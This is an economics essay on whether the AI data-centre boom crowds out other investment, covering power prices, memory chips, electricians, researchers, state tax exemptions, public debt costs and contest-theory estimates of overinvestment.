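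Data centres are only one reason that power in PJM has become expensive. Utility Dive (2026) reported that wholesale power cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, up from $79.57 a year earlier. The monitor attributed $10.48 of the 2026 price to data centres. That would explain only 28% of the rise, even if data centres had added nothing to the price a year earlier. However, the estimate covers capacity alone and omits any effect on the price of the electricity itself or the cost of transmission.

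A new data centre can raise or lower the grid charges that other customers pay. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its lines and substations and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the grid charge is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing lines can carry the extra power, the charge falls to 8 cents for everyone. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on new equipment and spreads the cost evenly, the charge rises to 11.2 cents.

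Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that American states where electricity demand had grown faster since 2019 tended to have smaller increases in average prices. Many grids had spare capacity in those years, and new customers helped to pay for it. The PJM grid has now run out of spare capacity, so the finding is a poor guide to prices there, but it shows that large users need not raise other people's bills. Much depends on whether they pay for the equipment they need.

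High prices have not yet brought PJM enough new power plants. Lahvis and colleagues blame permits, sites, scarce equipment and the auction itself. A gas plant takes decades to repay its cost, but each auction guarantees a price for only one year. Investors must worry that the data centres will not arrive, or that PJM will change the rules again. Price caps protect customers but add to the worry about rule changes. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" in Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*.

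PJM has proposed making large new users carry more of the risk. From June 2027, it would cut power first in a shortage to new users of 50 megawatts or more that do not bring their own capacity (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). PJM would also stop buying capacity for them in the main auction. The plan was awaiting federal approval in August.

PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030, which suggests a shortage for the rest of the decade. But its forecasts of large loads have a mixed record. In the summer of 2025, these loads exceeded the forecast by 12% and 14% in two zones, while in three others the expected load did not appear at all. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts so much that a planned emergency purchase could shrink from 6.8 GW to 0.63 GW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement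 plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). In November, the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, arguing that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### Builders and power equipment

Data centre developers are hiring electricians and buying transformers and turbines that new power plants and grid connections also need. Construction workers in general look less scarce. Furman's figures show large falls in the construction of factories, offices and warehouses, which must have freed many workers for other projects. The shortage is mostly in electrical work, which is a far larger share of the work on a data centre than on a warehouse.

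Goldman Sachs found that contractors' margins on data centres are more than double those on other work, so they can afford to offer electricians higher pay. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that construction workers who moved to data centre sites often earned 25–30% more than before. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, so at first higher pay mostly moves electricians between sites. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year until 2034, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupation.

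But this shortage could ease quickly if the boom slows. A data centre needs a large electrical crew during construction and only a small staff afterwards, so data centres will occupy the same number of electricians only if developers keep starting new projects. Even if the pace of building levelled off, newly trained electricians could begin to take other work.

Equipment is harder to reallocate because buyers reserve it years in advance. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about 128 weeks in mid-2025. By the end of that year, GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had orders stretching into 2029. Lahvis and colleagues find that worldwide demand for such equipment has significantly raised the cost of building gas plants. A utility replacing an old plant pays that higher cost even if it serves no data centres.

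Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova plans to raise its output to about 24 GW of turbines a year by 2028. Manufacturers have reason to fear a repeat of the boom in gas plants around 2000, which ended in a collapse that left them with idle factories. Waits for turbines will probably shorten towards the end of the decade, or sooner if developers cancel projects.

### Memory chips

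Computers, phones and cars use memory chips called DRAM to hold the data they are working on. AI servers use some ordinary DRAM, along with a faster stacked version called high-bandwidth memory, which takes roughly three times as much silicon to hold the same amount of data. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's advanced memory, so when they shift production towards AI, they have much less capacity left for everything else.

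The effect on memory chip prices has been far larger than any effect in the bond market. TrendForce, a market research firm, predicted that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *DRAMpocalypse*, 2026). By October, a basic laptop memory chip cost $27.50, more than double its price a year earlier and the nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, 2026).

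Shops have passed the increase on to customers. One Hong Kong dealer told the news agency AFP that the price of 16 gigabytes of memory had risen from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500, and that his business had halved since the rises began (*AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch*, 2026). Some of his customers wait, and others settle for less memory. Wells writes that Micron announced it would leave the consumer memory business to concentrate on larger customers.

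Buyers of cheap devices lose the most. If memory adds $60 to the cost of every phone, covering it raises the price of a $200 model by 30% but that of a $1,000 model by only 6%. Consistent with this, *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026) reported weaker mass-market sales and a widening gap between premium brands and makers of cheaper devices. Small manufacturers also have little bargaining power. Memory now makes up 60% of the materials cost at Fairphone, a small Dutch phone maker, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*.

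Cars contain little memory relative to their price, but a missing chip can hold up a whole vehicle. Chinese carmakers face sharper shortages than most because smart cars, which need more memory, are spreading quickly in China (Huang 2026, *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed*). Carmakers elsewhere have been securing supplies and absorbing some of the cost (*AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains*, also by Huang). Some of the cost still reaches buyers. Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* lists cars, laptops and televisions among the goods that AI demand for memory has made more expensive.

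In December 2025 the research firm IDC (2025) thought the shortage could last well into 2027. By summer 2026 Samsung's finance chief expected it to deepen in 2027 and supply to stay tight through 2028. Chipmakers are adding factories, including one Micron is building in Idaho that it expects to start production in 2027, but a factory takes years to build and then more time to reach full output.

Memory prices seem to be nearing the most that ordinary buyers will pay. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of only 13–18% for the third quarter, because phone and computer makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. Prices would still be rising, and the slowdown comes partly from people going without. Still, of the inputs discussed here, memory seems the most likely to go from shortage to glut. The industry has a long history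 of overbuilding after shortages, and the new factories could make ordinary DRAM if AI demand disappoints.

### Researchers

Universities cannot quickly replace experienced AI researchers, and companies have been hiring them away for two decades. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) studied these moves in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, using OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications. They found that many leading researchers had moved into industry over the previous decade, particularly to large technology firms. Young, highly cited researchers at top institutions were the most likely to move. After researchers moved, their published work tended to be less novel and have less impact.

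The method misses work that companies don't allow researchers to publish, so somebody who does excellent secret work at Google would look less productive in OpenAlex. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* by linking publications to American employment and earnings records. They could then follow 42,000 AI researchers between jobs, even when they stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

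Higher pay is an obvious reason for researchers to move to industry. The threshold for the top 1% of earners in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. In universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who moved permanently to industry earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. They published 65% fewer papers a year and received more than six times as many patents, although from a low base. The patents are a sign that they kept producing useful work, but others cannot build on patented work as freely as on published papers.

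In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used data on 150,000 computer scientists to estimate that public research loses about 1,000 AI papers a year and 2,000 papers in other areas of computer science. The loss in other areas is the clearer case of displacement, because the companies were hiring for AI. Miserocchi and colleagues also compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance made a move to a top technology firm more likely, so public success in research helps companies decide whom to recruit.

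The number of papers is a poor measure of their value, and some of the missing ones may have been unimportant. Companies also give researchers computing power that few universities can afford, which may make possible work that they could not have done at a university. The loss is easier to see in teaching, because a professor who leaves stops training doctoral students, so hiring today can reduce the number of researchers available later. By contrast, using electricity and memory chips does not make it harder to build the next power plant or factory.

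Some of the new supply of researchers has come from abroad. Over the period Akcigit and colleagues studied, the share of industry's AI researchers born in China rose by 3.8 percentage points and the share born in India by 2 points. Academics also earn a growing share of their income from second jobs, which let companies use their expertise without hiring them away from universities. Neither change has closed the pay gap, and these data end before most of the current boom. Of the four shortages, the shortage of researchers looks the least likely to ease on its own, because university pay has barely responded to twenty years of competition and a new researcher takes most of a decade to train.

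## Whether the money would have reached hospitals, energy, transport or schools

People who object to the cost of AI usually think it takes money from hospitals, schools, clean energy and public transport. Krugman argues that AI is crowding out other investment. He also sees no reason to trust that companies have chosen well, because the tax system subsidises data centres and private investors waste money too. Jim O'Neill, a former UK Treasury minister, asks in Gulf Times what the spending will have been for if AI cannot help with society's biggest problems. His main example is National Health Service (NHS) productivity.

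The opportunity-cost argument holds if hospitals and schools would have had cheaper loans and more builders without the boom, and if the public would have gained more from these services than from another data centre. This is true even if nobody took money out of a hospital's budget.

### The comparison with public transport

Spending on data centres is often compared with spending on public works. In April 2026, private data centre construction passed an annual rate of $50 billion, while public spending on transportation construction ran at $49.9 billion a year. Duprey reported these figures in *AI Data Center Construction Outstrips Transportation Spending as Roads and Bridges Crumble*, but described them as spending "in a single month". *Despite headwinds, data center construction hits record* (The Real Deal, 2026) makes clear that both are annual rates, so a month's spending on data centres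 was a little over $4 billion.

Duprey also concluded that the country now puts more capital into data infrastructure than into roads and bridges, but the official category he used covers airports and mass transit, not roads. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026), governments were spending $53.6 billion a year on transportation construction and another $149.2 billion on highways and streets.

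Spending on data centre construction has grown a great deal since April, reaching an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, up 93.9% in a year (Peck, 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*). That is about twice the public transportation total but still well below highways. These figures leave out racks and servers, as Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026) notes, so they miss most of what a data centre costs. On revised data, data centre spending probably overtook public transportation spending in 2025 rather than in April. Peck's growth rate implies data centre spending of about $54 billion in October 2025, slightly more than public transportation a month earlier.

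But a crossover does not show displacement, since one line can overtake another while both rise. The table instead shows whether building in the four sectors fell, using Census Bureau figures to compare the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. The margins of error are 90% ranges calculated from the Bureau's standard errors.

| Type of construction | Spending, January–September 2026 | Change on 2025 | Margin of error |
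|---|---|---|---|
| Public transportation | $39.3 billion | +4.1% | ±3.1 points |
| Public highways and streets | $113.6 billion | +2.7% | ±4.4 points |
| Public health care | $13.9 billion | +7.2% | ±3.6 points |
| Private health care | $42.5 billion | −4.5% | ±2.8 points |
| Public education | $86.2 billion | −2.3% | ±3.0 points |
| Private education | $18.9 billion | −3.5% | ±4.8 points |
| Power, public and private | $136.1 billion | +5.9% | ±0.8 points |

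Only private health care shows a clear fall. Private hospitals and clinics often borrow to build, so one would expect high interest rates to hurt them in particular. But the Bureau does not adjust the figures for inflation, so the small increases for highways and public transportation could be due entirely to rising prices.

### What the companies would have done instead

The main objection to the popular argument is that the money would not necessarily have gone to public services if companies had not spent it on AI. Duprey concedes that there is no "direct line-item swap" between data centres and public budgets. If Microsoft cancelled a $1 billion data centre, it would probably buy back its own shares, repay debt or invest in another of its businesses. Krugman cites the $80 billion Meta spent on the "metaverse", a virtual-reality project it has since largely given up, to show that companies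 can invest badly. The example also suggests that money kept out of AI could easily have gone into something less useful.

If Microsoft bought back shares, the shareholders who sold would put most of the $1 billion into other shares and bonds. A little might go into a hospital's bonds, and the hospital could then borrow slightly more cheaply. But it would still build a new ward only if it expected insurers or the government to pay for the patients' care. Funding for schools and bus services depends even more directly on legislators' votes.

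It is mostly true that the money spent on AI would not otherwise have gone to hospitals, energy, transport or schools. The argument is weaker for electricians and transformers, because a hospital project that already has funding can still lose its contractor to a data centre. And the AI boom does affect government budgets, through taxes and public debt.

### Federal write-offs and state exemptions

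A company normally deducts the cost of equipment from its taxable profit over several years. The US One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 permanently allowed companies to deduct the whole cost of most equipment in the first year, if they acquired it after 19 January 2025. Under the earlier law, the share they could deduct at once was shrinking and would have reached zero in 2027. The 2025 law also restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs.

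A company that buys $1 million of servers and pays corporate tax at 21% saves $210,000 in tax whether it deducts the price immediately or over several years. The ordinary schedule for computers spreads that saving over six tax years, which makes it worth about $193,000 today if the company discounts future money at 5% a year. Deducting the full price at once is therefore worth about $17,000 more, or 1.7% of the price. This subsidy is small compared with the returns AI companies expect, and other businesses get it for their equipment too. Public schools and non-profit hospitals get nothing from it because they pay no corporate income tax. The government's immediate loss of revenue is much larger than the subsidy, because companies postpone tax they would have paid this year.

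State tax breaks cost more relative to the budgets they come from. Most American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply about $28 billion of equipment per gigawatt, so an exemption from a 6% sales tax would be worth about $1.7 billion per gigawatt. States wrote most of these laws when data centres were much smaller, and their forecasts of what the exemptions would cost have been far too low.

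| State | Earlier official estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million a year | $1.6 billion, fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | $130 million for 2025 | More than $1 billion, fiscal 2025 |
| Georgia | About $330 million for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion, fiscal 2026 |

The Virginia figures come from Bloomberg Government, which also reports that the cost in Illinois rose from $10 million to $370 million in four years. AJC's *Data Surge* (2026) is the source for Texas. The Georgia figures come from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies and wants to end these exemptions. According to AutoInformed's summary of the group's 2026 report, Georgia's local governments stand to lose another $1.1 billion in 2026. Fourteen states do not disclose what their exemptions cost, according to *Several States Didn't Report Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks, Study Says* (Hardy,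 2026).

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, denies that the exemptions are subsidies. It argues that states usually exempt the machines businesses use to make things, and that a data centre's servers are such machines. Economists generally agree that a sales tax should fall on final purchases, since a tax on machinery gets passed on in prices and then taxed again. The principle applies less well where a state does not tax cloud services, because the state then collects nothing on either the servers or the services they provide.

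Forgone revenue also overstates the loss if some data centres came only because of the exemption. For example, ten data centres might each owe $10 million in sales tax on equipment, which the exemption waives, and $4 million in other state taxes. With the exemption, all ten come and the state collects $40 million. If seven would have come without it, they would have paid $98 million. The state therefore loses $58 million, although the official figure for forgone revenue would be $100 million. If only two would have come without the exemption, they would have paid $28 million, and the state gains $12 million by offering it.

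Nobody knows how much data centre construction would go ahead without tax breaks. Moore (2026), in *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*, reports signs that much of it would, and by March more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their tax breaks. The State of Georgia warns in an analysis that repeal could create uncertainty and deter firms that plan to expand. Both may be true, since a company set on building in America can still choose between neighbouring states. In that case, each state has a reason to offer the exemption, but together the states lose revenue on data centres that one of them would have had anyway. The AI Now Institute, in *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators*, proposes that Congress disqualify data centres from such incentives nationwide, which would end this competition between states.

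Some states have sought a compromise on tax exemptions for data centres. In April 2026 Washington State kept its exemption for new data centres but ended it for replacement servers, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). Taxing replacement servers is unlikely to make a company leave a data centre it has already built, so the state probably loses few projects by collecting this revenue.

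### Interest on public debt

If the boom raises interest rates, governments pay more to borrow. The US Treasury has to refinance something like $10 trillion of debt a year, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points costs it an extra $10 billion a year:

**$10 trillion × 0.001 = $10 billion**

That is more than half of the $18.8 billion a year that American governments currently spend on building hospitals and clinics. If rates stay higher for long enough, the increase will spread to the whole federal debt of more than $30 trillion, and the annual cost will triple.

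How much of this is due to AI depends on how much AI has raised interest rates, which is disputed. Goldman Sachs estimated a rise of 0.05 points for company borrowing. The same rise on government debt would cost $5 billion a year. Mortgage rates rose by about 1.3 points in 2026. If Treasury rates rose as much and AI caused half of it, the cost would be $65 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the 2025 tax law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, so Congress has also been pushing rates up.

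The boom also raises tax revenue. In Furman's simulation, it increases GDP by 0.6%, or about $200 billion a year, once the rise in share prices is included. The federal government collects roughly 17% of GDP, so it would receive around $34 billion more before deductions for AI equipment. On the lower estimates of the boom's effect on interest rates, the extra revenue exceeds the government's extra interest costs for now.

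When interest costs rise, Congress can borrow more instead of cutting spending. States and school districts have much less freedom, since nearly all states must balance their operating budgets. A district that borrows $100 million over 30 years to build schools pays about $70,000 a year more, close to one teacher's average salary, if its rate is 4.1% instead of 4%. An increase of a full percentage point would add $720,000 a year.

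Public services also buy the same things that data centres do. Hospitals use a lot of electricity, and schools buy computers. If higher memory prices add $60 to the price of a laptop, a school district replacing 10,000 laptops must spend another $600,000. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, says other construction projects are "being held back" (Obando 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*).

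### Biotechnology and health research

AI may also draw investment away from other fields by taking up investors' attention, for example in venture capital. Venture funds buy stakes in young companies, and a partner who spends the year on AI deals has less time for biology. AI companies received 64% of the world's venture funding in the third quarter of 2026, or $102 billion of $159 billion, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The share was 46% a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In the United States, it rose from 10% to 65% in a decade, according to the venture industry's association (NVCA, 2026), and then to 82.7% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026).

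A falling share for everyone else does not have to mean less money, though. Subtracting AI from the totals gives the following.

| | AI companies | All other companies |
|---|---|---|
| World, third quarter of 2025 | $45 billion | $53 billion |
| World, third quarter of 2026 | $102 billion | $57 billion |
| US, average nine months of 2025 | $167 billion | $90 billion |
| US, first nine months of 2026 | $427 billion | $89 billion |

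Funding outside AI was roughly flat. This comparison is imprecise because the firms that collect the data revise them and the term "AI company" is loosely defined. The category includes many health-care and life-science firms, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*. Funding for a start-up that designs drugs with AI may therefore be counted under AI instead of biotechnology.

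Much of the AI money was never available to biotechnology. NVCA estimates that about 30% of it involves cloud companies funding AI developers, who then spend the money on cloud computing. Excluding the largest AI deals, life sciences' share of American venture funding is around 20%, its historical average.

In 2025 there was still a good case that AI was hurting biopharmaceutical start-ups. They raised $6.8 billion in the third quarter, just 5.6% of all venture funding and their lowest share on record, according to PitchBook's *2025年三季度生物制药风险投资趋势* (2025) ("Biopharma venture capital trends, third quarter of 2025"). PitchBook blamed investors' focus on AI, but also the difficulty of selling stakes. Only 8 biotechnology companies had listed on the stock market by September 2025, compared with 22 in 2024. PitchBook-NVCA (2025) links the weak listings to Washington's uncertain research funding,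 threat of price controls and hostile talk about vaccines.

Biotechnology funding then recovered while the AI boom accelerated, which is hard to reconcile with AI being the main cause of the earlier decline. *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment* (Wu, 2026) reports that at least 68 biotechnology companies raised more than $9.1 billion in the first half of 2026, the best first half since 2022 among the investors Wu tracked. British biotechnology companies raised 44% more in the third quarter than a year earlier (*Biotech venture capital heads for record year*, Healthcare Today, 2026), even though total UK venture funding fell (*UK biotech poised for record VC year after maintaining recovery momentum*, Barrie, 2026).

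The youngest companies did not share in the recovery. Deals of $100 million or more made up 76% of the money in Wu's count, and most of the companies already had a drug in trials. Maddox (2026) reports in *‘It’s certainly not easy’* that the average first round for Boston start-ups that had not yet reached human trials fell by 40% in a year. Investors may prefer to make their riskiest bets on AI. High interest rates would produce the same pattern, because they reduce the present value of a drug ten years from sale more than that of one three years away. Maddox raises a less worrying possibility, that funding is returning to normal after unusually generous years.

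Funding for public research depends on Congress and the administration. In 2025 the Trump administration ended or froze thousands of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and proposed cutting its budget by about 40%. Congress rejected most of that cut. AI investment had no visible part in these decisions. It also did not cause the largest loss to American health care in these years, the reduction in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress made that reduction in the 2025 tax law, and the CBO estimated it at roughly $900 billion over ten years. The Medicaid reduction gives private hospitals a reason to build less that is unrelated to interest rates.

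### Clean energy

Global investment in clean energy is too large for AI to have left the sector short of capital. In *World Energy Investment 2025*, the International Energy Agency expected clean energy investment to reach a record $2.2 trillion that year, about five times the capital expenditure of the five biggest hyperscalers.

American wind and solar developers lost more from the 2025 tax law, which ended the main tax credits for projects that start construction after July 4, 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. The deadlines gave developers a reason to start projects early, so part of the recent growth in power construction may be work that would otherwise have been done later. The Census figures also include gas plants and other fossil-fuel projects, so they cannot show how much of the growth was in clean energy.

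AI both hinders and helps investment in energy. A solar farm costs almost nothing to run once it is built, so most of the price of its power goes to repaying the investment, and higher interest rates hurt it more than they hurt a gas plant. Transformers and electricians are also harder to get. But technology companies sign long-term contracts to buy power, which help developers borrow on better terms. Start-ups gain too, and International Business Times reports that energy companies were among those that raised at least $10 billion of venture capital in the third quarter of 2026. Of the four sectors, energy is where AI has most plausibly crowded in investment, although some of the new investment is in gas.

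### Transport

American transport had a funding problem long before data centres became important. The federal fuel tax pays for much of the highway programme, but Congress has kept it at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and inflation has eroded more than half its value. Duprey cites a Pew estimate that states will fall $89.3 billion short of their transport infrastructure needs over the next decade. He also cites engineers who expect households to face about $700 a year in extra costs if Congress lets the 2021 infrastructure law expire without a replacement. Legislators decide whether to raise the tax and replace the law, and spending did not fall in the first nine months of 2026.

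Tax exemptions for data centres are the only sizeable link between AI investment and money for public services. Virginia, Texas and Georgia alone give up about $5 billion a year through them, while the transport shortfall across all states averages $8.9 billion a year. Ending the exemptions would not recover all of the lost revenue, and legislators might spend what they did recover on something else or cut taxes. Even so, the sums are similar enough that a state with poor roads has good reason to compare them.

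Higher input prices probably matter more for electric railways and electric bus depots than for roads, because they require transformers and electricians, which data centres also need. Roadbuilding requires asphalt and earthmoving machines, which data centres use in modest amounts.

### Schools and universities

School construction fell slightly in the first nine months of 2026, by less than the margin of error. The federal government's $190 billion of pandemic aid to schools ended in 2024, and pupil numbers are falling in much of the country, so some decline was likely even without AI.

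AI investment affects school funding most directly through state budgets, because education is one of the largest state expenses. Virginia's legislature ended its regular 2026 session without a budget because of a dispute over the tax exemption for data centres, as the National Taxpayers Union notes. But data centres can also fund schools through local property taxes. Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (2024), found in *Data Centers in Virginia* that they supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the five places where the industry was most established. A county with many data centres may therefore have more money for its schools, while a distant county in the same state shares the cost of the exemption and gets little in return.

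Universities have lost staff to AI companies, but their worst recent financial shocks came from the US federal government. It disrupted research grants, and a 2025 law raised the tax on the investment income of the richest private universities from 1.4% to as much as 8%.

Health care can be a bigger competitor for education funding than AI is. O'Neill notes that Britain spent about 5% of GDP each on health and education in the late 1970s. It now spends close to 12% on health, more than double what it spends on education, and he argues that this growth makes cuts elsewhere hard to avoid. The rise in health spending, about seven points of GDP, is nearly twice the share of GDP that Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI investment to take in the United States.

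### What a public dollar buys

When public money is at stake, it is possible to compare what it would have achieved in different uses. Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser did this for 133 American policy changes in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (2020), using a measure called the marginal value of public funds (MVPF):

**MVPF = what the recipients would pay for the policy ÷ its net cost to the government**

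The net cost is the initial spending minus any later savings and extra tax revenue. Suppose the government spends $100 on a child's health care that the family values at $150. The child grows up healthier, earns more and pays an extra $60 in tax (in today's money). The net cost is $40, and the MVPF is 150 ÷ 40, or 3.75. If the extra tax had been $100 or more, the policy would have paid for itself, and Hendren and Sprung-Keyser would call its MVPF infinite.

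"A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies" compares US policies by the benefit to recipients per dollar of net cost to the government. Spending on the health and education of children in low-income families had the highest values, averaging above 5, and many of these programmes paid for themselves. Most policies aimed at adults scored between 0.5 and 2. Children have longer to benefit, and the government has longer to collect tax on what they earn.

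The same method works for the ten imaginary data centres, whose exemption cost the state $58 million. The seven that would have come anyway gain the full $10 million each. The other three gain less, because part of their tax saving only offsets whatever made the state unattractive to them. If those three gain an average of $5 million each, the total gain is $85 million and the MVPF is about 1.5. That is respectable for a policy aimed at adults, but most of the $85 million goes to shareholders in other states. The MVPF would be much lower if the state counted only gains to its own residents, unless the data centres brought local benefits beyond the taxes already included.

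What a government gives up thus depends on what it cuts. If it pays an extra $10 billion of interest by cutting children's programmes with an MVPF of 5, families lose something worth $50 billion to them. If it cuts a programme with an MVPF of 1, the loss is $10 billion. (Bondholders receive the interest, so this is the loss to the people who used the programme and not to the whole country.)

The averages come from past programmes, and the next dollar may do less good, especially where the best opportunities already have funding. They also cover only public money. Companies fund most of the $840 billion a year themselves, so the MVPF applies only to the tax breaks and the interest, which are a small fraction of that sum.

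### AI inside the same services

Supporters of AI investment reply that it could help hospitals and schools do more with their existing budgets. O'Neill wants governments and industry to plan for this, and thinks productivity may be easier to raise in health care than in teaching.

The best evidence so far comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI scored each image for risk, then one radiologist read most of the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The AI system cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of further follow-up. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and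 caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

Results for paperwork are more modest. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 American doctors to use one of two AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, or to work as usual. One tool reduced the time doctors spent on each note by almost 10%, while the other had no clear effect. Savings of this size may make a doctor's day easier without freeing enough time to see another patient.

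*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary school pupils worked with an AI chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to pupils outside the programme, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain probably came from the additional teaching time rather than the AI.

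These trials make it likely that AI can save labour in some public services, and radiologists are scarce enough for a 44% saving to matter. The trials give weaker support for the current scale of investment. The software that reads mammograms is specialised and needs very little computing power compared with what a 200-megawatt campus provides, and hospitals could still buy it if AI companies were building half as many data centres. Tutoring and note-taking use large language models, but the models of 2024 and 2025 were already good enough for these trials. The extra hundreds of billions would be justified only if public services gained from much more capable models, or from the same ones at a far lower price, and these trials tested neither.

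## Whether companies are investing more in AI than society gains

Companies choose AI projects for their private return, so the amount they invest can differ from what would be best for society. They tend to invest too much when their profit would come largely at their rivals' expense, and too little when most of the benefit would go to customers and imitators. AI companies are racing one another and also producing knowledge that others use, so both problems may exist at once.

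### Racing for the same prize

In what economists call a contest, several firms spend money in pursuit of a prize that only one can win, and the losers get nothing back. In the simplest version, n equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each keeps adding money until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar. When all the firms do this, their total spending is:

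**V × (n − 1) ÷ n**

Five firms competing for a $100 billion prize therefore spend $80 billion, or $16 billion each. A one-in-five chance of the prize is worth $20 billion, which leaves each firm an expected profit of $4 billion. If all five spent $8 billion instead, their chances would be the same and each would expect to make $12 billion. But no firm gains by cutting back alone. If one spent $10 billion while the others stayed at $16 billion, its chance of winning would fall to 13.5% and its expected profit to $3.5 billion. Total spending rises with the number of rivals, from $50 billion with two firms to $90 billion with ten.

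How much of the $80 billion is wasted depends on what it produces. If $20 billion would have been enough to develop the technology, the other $60 billion may only have decided which firm got the profits. The waste is smaller if competition speeds up the work or if the losers' data centres can still serve customers. The formula also leaves out what customers gain. If the technology is worth $200 billion more to them than they pay for it, society gains far more than the $80 billion spent, though it would have gained even more with less duplication.

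Shortages can make an investment race worse. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms may try to secure scarce chips and electricity through long contracts, which they would have to honour even if demand was lower than expected.

### An estimate of the excess

In *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) applied contest theory to the AI boom, assuming that a few firms will end up with most of the revenue and that committing money early gives a firm a head start. Firms fund part of their investment with debt and by taking stakes in one another. Their equipment is specialised, so if many of them have to sell it at once, they get low prices, and the losses grow with their debts.

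Rungcharoenkitkul used company accounts and disclosed deals to set the model's numbers, and found that firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or about three times as much where demand is less elastic. Demand is elastic when a lower price attracts many more purchases, so if AI companies double their capacity and prices fall, new users take up much of the added capacity. When demand is inelastic, the companies mostly take customers from each other, which probably explains the larger excess.

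A ratio of 1.5 means a third of the investment is excessive, and a ratio of three means two-thirds is. If those shares applied to the $440 billion a year that Americans are spending on data centres above the old trend, about $150 billion or $290 billion a year would be excessive. This is only an illustration, because the model covers a particular group of firms, not all of that spending.

The estimate also assumes that a few winners will take most of the market. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) offer some support for this in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*. They think the most likely outcome is that customers who have built AI into their operations will find it hard to switch, so the leading groups of companies could stay dominant even when better products appear. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) expects profits to move away from AI models towards trusted data, reliable service and help with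 putting AI to use. If he is right, model developers are competing for a smaller prize than they expect. They could still overspend, because their investment depends on the prize they expect.

Debt makes a disappointment more damaging. In BIS's version of the analysis, the sector's surplus (its revenue minus investment and debt payments) shrinks as companies commit more money. If AI is half as productive as expected and some funding is withdrawn, the surplus could become negative. Rungcharoenkitkul also found that larger booms end in deeper busts and that one firm's failure can spread to others, especially when a few firms are at the centre of the financing.

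Companies may also ignore how automation affects each other's sales. A firm that replaces its workers with AI saves their wages, but those workers then buy less from other firms. In one of the BIS's long-run scenarios, this lost spending eventually makes further automation unprofitable, and economic growth rises at first, then falls below its historical trend of 2% a year. This has not happened on any large scale, and governments could offset it by taxing the owners' gains and supporting displaced workers. It would still be a social cost that no individual firm has reason to count.

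### Gains that companies cannot keep

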